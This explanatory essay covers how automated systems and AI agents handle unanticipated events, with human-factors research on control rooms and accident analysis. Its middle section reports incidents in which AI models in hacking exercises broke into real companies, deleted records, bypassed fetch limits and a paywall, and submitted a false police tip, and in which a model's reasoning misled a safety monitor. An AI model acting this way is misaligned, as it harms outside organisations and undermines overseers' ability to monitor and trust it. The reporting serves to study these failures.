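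In that incident, a taxi tried to pass police cars that were making a "traffic break" on a freeway near San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so that crews can clear the road ahead. No sign or marking tells drivers what to do. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before encountering it, but slowed down and stayed behind because the officer clearly did not want anyone to overtake. Hogan handled an unfamiliar event by working out what someone else was trying to achieve.

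California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Staying off freeways is a crude fix that makes passengers' journeys slower, but it works against every cause of these entries, including those that engineers have not found.

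Waymo filed both November recalls on the 19th. The one about hand signals followed a collision in which a taxi obeyed an officer directing traffic and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The software update for that recall should help at junctions where an officer has taken over from the lights. It does not address Hogan's question of what a car should do when the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

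Most of the recalls involved situations that Waymo had foreseen. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the cars as meeting unexpected situations that they have "no script to handle", which may be true of the traffic break, but the software did have responses to school buses, floods and construction zones. The cars missed the cue that should have triggered the response, or another rule overrode it, or the response was too weak. Engineers can correct these faults one at a time, but the faults are harder to find in advance than a missing script, because a reviewer checking the list of situations would find each of them covered.

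### What a fleet learns and shares

The argument for repairing faults after each surprise is that one repair reaches the whole fleet. When Waymo corrects its software, every car has the correction within about two weeks, including cars in cities where the problem has never come up. By contrast, when one person learns to stay behind a weaving police car, other drivers don't learn it too. Hogan expects the taxis to become good citizens in this way, "recall by recall".

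Updates can spread faults just as widely. A routine release introduced the school bus problem, which then affected cars across the fleet. Shared software also makes the cars' errors less independent. Seven taxis with the same software made the same kind of mistake on the same day in May, whereas human drivers misread a set of cones in different ways and at different times.

The number of recalls alone is not enough to judge whether the cars are getting better. Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 to about 4,500 over the period, and a larger fleet will meet more unusual situations even if each car handles them better. In February the fleet was driving over four million miles a week. At that rate, the 11 entries into closed lanes last autumn would come to about one for every two million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because the total includes miles on ordinary streets. Without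 a similar figure for human drivers, who also enter roadworks by mistake, it is hard to know whether either rate is bad.

Crashes are easier to compare. Waymo estimates that its rate of serious crashes is 95 percent below that of human drivers, and Rivers repeats this figure. If it is close to correct, taking the taxis off all roads after every surprise could lead to more serious crashes than it prevented. But the estimate is the company's own, and such comparisons are reliable only if the people and taxis drive on similar roads in similar conditions. Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

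Even a perfect comparison of crashes would miss most of the trouble in San Francisco, which came from stalled cars. If a stalled taxi holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the delay doesn't count towards the taxi company's crash rate. California's new rules should make such harm easier to measure, because they require companies to report immobilised vehicles as well as collisions.

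## AI agents that act without a script

When a Waymo taxi cannot decide what to do, its fixed fallback is to stop and ask a remote worker. AI agents often have no such fallback. These agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser. After receiving a goal in ordinary words, an agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes repeating this cycle thousands of times without a person stepping in.

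Suppose the owner of the cold house needs a new pressure sensor for the boiler. A scripted program that orders parts from one supplier will probably stop with an error if the supplier redesigns its website. An agent can read the new pages or find the sensor elsewhere. But if the owner's card has expired and a housemate's card is saved in the browser, the agent may pay with the housemate's card.

To get round the redesigned website, the agent has to solve an unfamiliar problem, but to leave the housemate's card alone, it has to recognise that the situation no longer matches the one its instructions described. An agent can be very good at the first and poor at the second.

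### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures the first ability. The agent plays small turn-based games that come with no instructions. It has to find out what each action does and how to win, then plan its moves. It scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference suggests that performance depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

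This progress bears on an argument that learning from past data cannot prepare a machine for surprises. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) makes the argument for mobile phone networks. Most machine learning looks for the settings that minimise the average loss, weighting each event's loss by its probability. An event with a loss of 10,000 and a probability of one in a million adds only 0.01 to the average. As the probability approaches zero, so does the contribution, and training does not specifically prepare the machine for the event.

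The mathematics assumes the loss stays fixed as the event becomes rarer. It also doesn't rule out that skills learned on common problems carry over to rare ones. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest they do, at least for puzzles like those in the benchmark.

The games barely test the second ability. Every available move is allowed, nothing on the screen belongs to anyone else, and the only penalty for a bad move is lost points. A player that keeps trying things until something works will do well, even if it would also keep trying things with the housemate's card.

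### Four exercises that reached real companies

The AI company Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models before release. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which these exercises went wrong. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they gained access to real organisations' systems.

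Claude Mythos 5 got onto the internet early in its run and later published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security scanners, installed it, and the model then entered one security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag where it was supposed to look, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloading user data and deleting records.

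In the other two incidents, the task had become impossible. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down at the exercise's 24-hour limit. It searched for the target and broke into someone else's neighbouring system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but a second configuration error had disabled the quit command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside machine.

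Anthropic did not anticipate these incidents in its pre-release testing. Its released models have safeguards to stop people from using them for hacking, but the models in these exercises ran without those safeguards. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real.

### What the models made of the evidence

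Mythos 5 encountered many signs that it was on the real internet. To find out how clear they were, Anthropic's researchers showed the result of each action, on its own, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning only three times, about 1 percent of the total. It described 72 percent of the results as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

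On one of those three occasions, the model wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It next wrote that uploading the software to the real repository would not be okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Lalande similarly attributed the star's movement to measurement error, though with better reason, since measurement errors were more common than moving stars.

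The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time. Only telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet kept it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22 percent of replays. A better situation assessment would therefore not have been enough, because the model's assessment had little effect on its actions.

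Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise because the website was reachable and the name matched. In replays, adding a record that the business was years old only reduced how often the model acted against the company from 69 to 67 percent. Information about what the model was allowed to do had a much larger effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

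The internal research model at least tested whether the internet was real, although it drew the wrong conclusion. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but that offers little reassurance, because in replays from the same moment it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

### How Anthropic judged the incidents

In its first account, in July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and kept going when they might do harm. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued any goal except the flag.

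The earlier reading has some merit, because the instructions were false and asked for an attack. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case that no configuration error can explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

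Anthropic was judging its own product, and it relied heavily on other models to classify the transcripts. METR, an outside research group, agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The comparisons between replays are the strongest evidence, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should skew the results on both sides about equally.

The incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. That total can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because few of those runs can have combined an impossible task with an open connection.

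### Repeating a step and finding another way

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, list what automated systems may do when no rule fits: fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. Most of the scripted failures described so far fit this list. Waymo's taxis stood still at dark junctions, and MCAS kept pushing the nose of the 737 MAX down long after it should have stopped.

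MCAS repeated a single movement, which the pilots could counter in the same way each time, but an agent can keep changing its approach. When Mythos 5 could not register an account because it lacked an email address, it tried many providers, then looked for a phone number, then for money to pay for one. A script would have stopped at the missing email address. The agent's ability to solve new problems, which ARC-AGI-3 rewards, made the failure worse.

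An agent's own recent actions also seem to make it more likely to continue on the same course. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40 percent when three turns came in between. These replays started when the model was already deep into its plan, so an instruction at the beginning might work differently. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on a single warning at the start of a 30-hour task.

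Unlike a stuck gauge, an AI agent can mislead an operator with the reasons it gives for its actions. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions as suspicious because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about half.

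### A list of forbidden actions

The natural remedy of telling the agent what it must not do is also a script, and it can have gaps. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

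Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took over two months to find and report it. Prohibiting form submissions would prevent a repeat. It would also stop the agent from using a search box on many websites, unless whoever wrote the instructions could say which forms matter.

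In other cases, the agent worked around an existing restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used link-shortening services to get past limits on which pages they could fetch, and models that reached data behind a paywall. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that one model obtained vote totals from a Georgia dashboard whose data is normally for sale. It did not access voter registration records. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents, and their direct effects were small. They are perhaps more relevant to everyday use, because nobody had asked for an attack.

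### When to stop, ask or continue

The right choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong about its situation and on how much harm each error would do. Suppose an agent is about to enter a system that may belong to a real company. Waiting for a person's answer takes half an hour, abandoning the task wastes 20 hours of work, and breaking into a real company does damage equivalent to 2,000 hours of work. If the person says the system belongs to a real company, the agent abandons the task. The table gives the average number of hours lost with each choice.

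| Chance that the system is real | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 hours | 1.5 hours | 20 hours |
| 1% | 20 hours | 0.7 hours | 20 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.2 hours | 0.5 hours | 20 hours |

With these invented figures, the agent should ask unless the danger is very remote. If nobody is available to answer, it should stop whenever the chance of damage is above 1 percent. For a harmless action that it can easily undo, the possible damage is far smaller, so it should usually continue. Several of the nuclear crews reasoned this way when they checked that they could reopen a valve before closing it.

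The first column is the weak point because the agent has to estimate the chance itself. When researchers paused Mythos 5 and asked for the probability that its target was a real outside system, it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 percent or less, although it had received no new evidence. A safer design therefore requires approval for certain actions, such as those that are irreversible or affect outsiders, however confident the agent is.

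Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between systems that act by themselves unless a person interrupts and systems that cannot proceed until a person approves. They recommend requiring approval for decisions where an error could do major harm, and full automation where people are too slow to help, as in balancing a power grid within milliseconds. They propose this framework for infrastructure and have not tested it, but the distinction applies equally well to software agents. Being able to interrupt a model would not have helped 20 hours into an unattended exercise, because nobody was going to do it.

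Asking questions has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Too many questions can overwhelm the people who answer them, as happened to Waymo's remote staff, and someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Users also dislike being interrupted. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that had become impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The second skipped this practice and was penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it as the final model.

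The company now says leaving out the practice was a mistake. The two versions differed in both the practice and the penalty for questions, so comparing them can't show how much harm the penalty did. A later experiment isolates the effect of the practice somewhat better. A version trained on more tasks of this kind, along with other tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

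Agents may also fail to notice that they need more information. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents bug reports with important details removed, along with a simulated user who could supply those details. The agents struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones, but they did considerably better work when they asked questions.

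Giving an agent an acceptable way to quit seems to help. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The offer probably works best before the agent has found another way to continue. The early Opus 4.6 case shows that the mechanism for ending the task also has to work.

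### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what is now the company's first line of defence, a check that does not depend on the agent's judgement. It runs while the agent is working, blocks a forbidden action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

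A similar check in one of its products, a coding tool, blocks risky actions one at a time and turns to the user after three blocks in a row. Applied to the incident transcripts, it would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, because that run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the check was set to allow.

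The company has also added impossible exercises to its training and pre-release tests. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The program running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. A more awkward problem is that the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

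## How breakdowns are studied in the field and the simulator

Anthropic's researchers could replay an agent's run from the same moment many times, changing one piece of evidence each time. Researchers cannot do this with a control-room crew, because people remember the previous attempt. A more basic difficulty in studying people is that researchers cannot schedule an unanticipated event, because the experimenter who writes it into a scenario has anticipated it.

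Researchers study breakdowns by watching ordinary work, interviewing people about past incidents, reconstructing accidents and running simulated emergencies. The NRC has long collected data on operators in several ways, including experiments at Halden, and acknowledges that each has weaknesses.

### Watching ordinary work

In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants during normal operation. One control room consisted almost entirely of hard-wired gauges and switches, while the other was newer and had slightly more computer technology. People usually assumed that monitoring a plant on a normal day was a vigilance task, like the long periods of watching displays where little happens that Bainbridge described.

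Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, reports that the work was closer to problem solving. Some equipment in a large plant is usually under test or repair, so readings change and alarms light up for reasons that don't matter, and operators have to work out which changes do. Operators at both plants altered the control room to remove or reduce meaningless changes, make important information stand out, and create information that the designers had not intended to provide. Roth calls this "finishing the design". According to *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, the difficulties and strategies were much the same at both plants, so they probably did not come from the layout of one control room.

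After these two older control rooms, the team watched 11 operators in a more modern one for about 88 hours (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*). *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that these operators regulated their own workload to keep it manageable. They also needed to know more about the interface itself. Operators in the older rooms had to find ways to make the panels more flexible, because a hard-wired gauge always shows the same thing in the same place. Computer screens can show almost anything, so operators in the modern room had to narrow the options to suit the situation. Research for the NRC, which combined site visits with simulator studies, found that operators did worse at running the plant when arranging their displays took up their attention.

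Observers are unlikely to see an unanticipated event. If a plant has one a year, the chance that it falls within 88 hours of observation is about 1 percent (88 / 8,760). Field studies therefore show how operators stay ready for such events, but not how well their methods work when one happens.

### What a workaround reveals

Suppose a pump is away for repair for three weeks, and the low-flow alarm on its pipe stays lit the whole time. An operator sticks a note beside the light with the date the pump is due back, and tightens the alarm limit on the backup pump to get an earlier warning than usual.

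Both changes point to gaps in the design. The designers assumed that low flow always meant trouble, so the panel has no way to mark an alarm as expected. They also chose one fixed limit for the backup pump, although its flow matters more when no other pump is available. An analyst can find such gaps by asking what the operator gained from each workaround and why the panel didn't already provide it. The workaround may also be a hazard, because if the note stays up after the pump returns to service, the next shift may ignore a real loss of flow.

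*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes similar behaviour in hospitals. Doctors set up one new device so that they would rarely have to touch it at the busiest moments, even though this cancelled out many of its supposed advantages. Researchers also recorded which menu options doctors used on a computerised patient monitor during its first three months in cardiac surgery. The doctors kept to a limited set, which made the monitor simpler to use.

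Such adaptations can hide a flaw from the people who could fix it, because the device appears to work smoothly. The flaw shows up when circumstances are unusual and the workaround fails, and it then looks like the user's mistake. Woods and two co-authors examined six months of incidents in one medical service. When an incident involved a badly designed computer system, the hospital's review rarely considered the design and focused on the individuals.

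Organisations can miss these gaps from the start. Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, interviewed nine people who select and test automation at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The airport plans to automate its ground operations by 2050, with projects such as automated boarding bridges and self-driving wheelchairs. The interviewees tended to test the technology on site and leave questions about workers' roles until later. Workers and project staff rarely kept learning from each other after a pilot ended, although many workarounds develop only after months of daily use.

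The same paper cites research by Fox and colleagues on "patchwork", the troubleshooting and improvising that workers do when an AI system falls short of what it is supposed to do. The Schiphol interviews cannot show how much patchwork the airport's projects need, because the researchers spoke to the people who introduce automation, not the ground staff who work with it.

### Asking people about past incidents

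Interviews can cover events that an observer might wait years to see. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, the interviewer goes through a single incident several times, looking for something different each time.

The interviewer first asks for an incident in which the owner's judgement made a difference. The owner chooses the January night when the radiators went lukewarm and tells the whole story without interruption.

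Next, the interviewer draws up a timeline and reads it back to the owner for correction. The owner noticed the cold at 7:00, looked for a fault code at 7:10 and found none, bled the radiators at 7:20, and checked the outdoor temperature on the display at 7:40. The interviewer marks the points where the owner's understanding changed or the owner could have acted differently.

In the third pass, the interviewer goes through each of these points in detail, asking what the owner could see, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered. The owner explains that they bled the radiators because trapped air had been the cause the winter before. They checked the outdoor temperature because they had seen frost on the window while drawing the curtains, and remembered that the boiler adjusts its heat to the weather.

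Finally, the interviewer asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. The owner says they would have given up and called an engineer if there had been no frost. A new tenant would not even have known that the boiler used an outdoor temperature.

The interview revealed something that the boiler's records could not contain, because the decisive clue was on the window. It also suggests displaying the outdoor temperature with the name of the place it comes from. Militello, Wong and colleagues explain in *Systematizing discovery cognitive task analysis* that researchers often use such methods early, before they have a hypothesis to test, and are most interested in findings that contradict what they thought they knew. A few interviews can reveal a clue that nobody had considered, but not how often people depend on it.

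The main weakness is the reliance on memory. People choose incidents they remember well, which may be the ones they handled well. The owner now knows about Birmingham, Alabama, so they may recall suspecting the weather service sooner than they did.

### Rebuilding an accident without hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975 by having participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read a supposed ending, which differed between groups, and Fischhoff asked them for the estimates they would have given without knowing it. People who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, compared with 57 percent among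 those who had read that the British won. The other endings also seemed more likely to the people who had read them, so the effect did not depend on one ending being especially plausible.

Woods and colleagues review later experiments in which people misremembered their own earlier predictions. Warning people about this hindsight bias did not remove it. Having them explain how each of the other outcomes could have happened, or list reasons for and against each one, worked better. Experts also judge decisions by their outcomes. In a 1991 study, anaesthetists rated identical care as substandard when the patient was harmed but acceptable when the patient was not.

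To counter this, accident analysts try to reconstruct, moment by moment, what the instruments showed, what the crew were attending to, what they knew and which goals they were trying to balance. They then look for why an action made sense to the person at the time, which Woods and colleagues call local rationality. The most tempting mistake is to assume that a crew had noticed something because it was displayed.

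*Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes the crash of a Boeing 737 near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. The aircraft was coming in to land with a failed radar altimeter (which measures height above the ground) on the captain's side. The crew knew about the failure but did not realise that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was using the faulty readings. The autothrottle set the power too low, and the aircraft stalled.

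The display showed what the autothrottle was doing, which in hindsight was a warning, but it used the same label for two different behaviours. The crew expected one of them during the approach, so even a careful reading of the display could have reassured them. An investigator who notices this will recommend a separate label for each behaviour instead of asking pilots to be more attentive.

One risk of the method is that an analyst determined to find a good reason for every action can usually think of one. Woods and colleagues accept that some actions are clearly wrong, but still want investigators to find out what led to them. Investigators also cannot tell from a single accident whether most crews would have done the same.

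### Writing a surprise for the simulator

A simulator can present the same event to many crews. Although the experimenter planned the event, it is still unanticipated for the crews if they have never met it and their procedures don't cover it. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, relied on this when they studied licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Experimenters can't script events they haven't imagined, so simulators are better for studying how people cope with gaps in their procedures than for finding those gaps.

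A scenario writer can start from a procedure and look for an assumption in it to break. The nuclear scenarios that Roth, Mumaw and Lewis used did this in several ways, such as making radiation appear after most crews had passed the step that checked for it. The event must also be physically possible, and the instruments must give the crew enough evidence to work out what is happening, or the results will reflect only luck.

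Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment on automation in a nuclear control room, which did not find the expected trade-off, used a fault that appeared three times. The crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. They could stop the flow by closing a second valve, the block valve. Later a separate disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical failure, brought the relief valves into use and exposed the same fault. It appeared again when the reactor shut down automatically.

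The researchers randomly assigned four versions of the scenario, with different valves and disturbances, to four levels of automation. Over repeated runs, some crews never found the remedy, and others found it late or were slow to apply it again when the circumstances changed. A problem can apparently still surprise crews after some repetition, provided the situation around it changes.

Researchers then have to infer what the crew were thinking. Crew members talk to one another as they work, so their reasoning is easier to follow than that of someone working alone. If an operator says "pressure should be climbing by now" and calls up a graph of the pressure, the remark reveals an expectation and the action shows how the operator tested it. Either alone is more ambiguous. An operator who closes a valve may have diagnosed a leak or may just be following a step in the procedure, which is why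 Roth and her colleagues singled out actions the current step had not called for. Silence is harder to interpret because people do not mention everything they notice.

Researchers can also measure more directly what operators know about the state of the plant. They can freeze the simulator and ask questions, but this interrupts the work. Researchers at Halden tried tracking where operators looked. In two studies the results agreed moderately well with answers to questions during a freeze (a correlation of about 0.5), but scoring the eye movements by hand took too much work. For the valve experiment, they waited until each scenario was over and asked operators how important various readings had been. This avoids interrupting the work, but operators have to answer from memory, and they already know how the scenario ended.

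### What counts as an automation failure

In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experimenters had too narrow an idea of how automation fails. In the typical experiment, they thought, an automatic function stops without explanation, whereas the failures in accidents are usually more complicated. They also rejected the opposite extreme of counting any misunderstanding of the automation as a failure, and proposed three categories in between.

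| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function or malfunctions | An autopilot loses its power supply |
| Systemic failure | The automation works as designed, but with bad data or outside its limits, or it masks another fault | MCAS responds to a faulty sensor |
| Interaction breakdown | Hidden modes or poor displays mislead the operator | A car speeds up on a slip road because of a setting the driver has forgotten |

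The journal published fifteen commentaries in reply, and several supported the complaint. Shayne Loft admitted that in most laboratory studies, including Loft's own, participants face a fixed number of failures at random times. They can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect a failure, whereas a pilot can learn that a sensor is unreliable in icing conditions.

Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and placed 93 failure events in the three categories. Of these, 82 were interaction breakdowns, mostly of one type, and only two studies used a systemic failure. The experiments lacked variety, as Skraaning and Jamieson had said, but sudden loss of a function was not the most common failure in driving research.

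Other commentators wanted a broader approach. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that researchers should study how whole systems of people and machines respond, because failures spread from one part to another. In one such study, participants played astronauts, mission controllers and others in a space mission while researchers introduced disturbances such as an asteroid strike on the moon. The researchers tracked who was talking to whom and looked for sudden changes in how predictable the pattern was, which would suggest that the team was reorganising.

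Cooke also describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three controlled a drone that photographed targets. In some trials part of the display failed, and team members worked around it by passing one another the missing information. In other trials the third member, whom the others took to be an AI, misunderstood requests. The other two then repeated the request until it worked, or gave up and moved on to the next target. Some assumed the mistake was their own because they thought the AI should know the task better than they did. People may therefore respond less flexibly to a failing AI agent than to a broken display, a difference to consider when applying older experiments to newer systems.

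One reply questioned whether the categories mattered to operators, because when automation goes wrong in flight, pilots must first stabilise the aircraft, often by switching the automation off, and can work out the exact cause later. This is often true, but the 737 MAX crews had to recognise what kind of problem they had before they could know what to switch off.

Mica Endsley and others objected that the scheme did not connect causes with effects and treated human and organisational slips as separate from problems the automation had caused. Some worried that this would encourage people to blame operators.

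Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they had wanted to help experimenters write realistic scenarios, not to explain accidents or assign blame. If "automation failure" covers every bad outcome, two experiments on it may have nothing in common. Skraaning and Jamieson did accept several additions, including failures caused by designers' lack of foresight, which Roth and others had pointed out and the pair agreed should have been there from the beginning. This addition brings the scheme much closer to the problem of unanticipated events. They also noted that none of the fifteen commentaries had defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic.

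The exchange also revived the argument about the valve experiment. Endsley criticised it for having too few participants and for asking operators to judge the readings afterwards, when hindsight could help them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had already added data from two more scenarios, which raised the study's statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists) to 94 percent. They still found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance. This answers the criticism of sample size well, at least for effects as large as those they were looking for. Their answer on hindsight is weaker. They argue that operators had the stuck valve in mind throughout, which is plausible, but knowing the ending could still have changed the ratings.

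### Searching for risky combinations

If experiments need more varied failures, someone has to find them. Safety engineers usually list hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and set aside the low scorers, a process called screening. On one scale for American air traffic, an event expected less than once in a billion hours of operation counts as "extremely improbable". Feary and Roth argue that such estimates often assume failures are independent. Screening may then discard conditions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. With 12 such conditions, an engineer who checks each one separately overlooks 66 pairs and 220 groups of three.

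Nobody can study every combination of faults and circumstances in depth, so Feary and Roth want analysts to search for the ones that would be hard for people to handle. The analyst starts with one difficulty, such as missing or misleading readings, conflicting goals, a late change of plan, or team members who cannot reach one another, and works out which faults and circumstances could produce it.

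Just before the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, an automatic collision-avoidance system gave one crew an instruction, and an air traffic controller gave them a different one almost immediately afterwards. The crew followed the controller, which was the wrong choice. An engineer who assessed the system and the controller separately could have found both reliable. An analyst looking for conflicting guidance would have had to ask what happens when the two disagree.

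A search should also cover common-cause events. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off all electrical power to several reactors, along with the means to monitor and control their cooling. The written procedures no longer applied, and operators used car batteries to power some instruments. Formal models of the work can guide the search by showing which goals may conflict. Feary and Roth cite a team that used such a model this way while designing a US Navy ship.

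Feary and Roth also cite Boeing figures on 75 fatal airliner accidents between 2003 and 2012, most of which involved no major component failure. These figures are a good reason to look beyond broken parts, but they do not show that a search would have found the dangerous combinations in time. The accidents Feary and Roth use as examples had already happened, and after Überlingen it seems obvious that someone should have looked for conflicting instructions. A fairer test would give analysts only what engineers knew before an accident, then check whether they flagged the real combination and how many others they flagged. The number flagged matters because a team with time to simulate twenty combinations would get little help from a list of a thousand.

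## Cognitive work analysis, step by step

A team's list of risky combinations will leave some out, however long the team searches. Rasmussen's group at the Risø laboratory in Denmark developed cognitive work analysis in the 1960s and 1970s. It starts by mapping the limits within which people can do a job, rather than by listing events. Designers then try to support any way of working within those limits.

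### Three ways to describe a job

Suppose a laundry washes everything at 30 °C, using water from a heated tank. Two pumps fill the tank with cold water, an electric heater warms the water, and a valve releases it to the washing machines.

A normative description sets out how the operator should do the job: start both pumps at six o'clock, switch on the heater once the tank is a quarter full, and open the valve at seven. A descriptive one records what operators actually do. They may start at half past five on Mondays because the tank has cooled over the weekend. A formative description gives the constraints that any way of doing the job must satisfy. The tank holds 10,000 litres, the heater burns out unless water covers it, and water that goes in must either stay in the tank or come out.

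Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, argue that designing for unforeseen events requires formative analysis. A prescribed sequence suits the conditions its author expected. Practice observed in past situations helps in a new one only if the same strategies happen to work there. Suppose a fire breaks out next door and the fire crew wants to draw water from the laundry's tank. No procedure covers this and no observer has seen it, but the system's limits still hold. The operator can use them to work out how long the water will last, and that the heater must be turned off before the level drops too far.

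*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) gives a real example of the trouble with relying on observed practice. Edwin Hutchins recorded step by step how a team of ten worked out a US Navy ship's position. When the gyrocompass failed, the crew reorganised the work so much that the record no longer described it. Such records also depend on the equipment in use, so they are a poor guide to work with tools that nobody has used yet.

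Cognitive work analysis has five parts.

| Analysis | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | Purposes, natural laws, equipment and rules | An abstraction hierarchy |
| Control tasks | Situations that recur, and the goals in each | A decision ladder for each task |
| Strategies | The control tasks | Different ways of doing each task, and what each demands |
| Social organisation | The work identified so far, and the people and machines available | Who could do which parts |
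| Worker competencies | All the demands identified so far | The skills, rules and knowledge that people need |

### The tank at five levels

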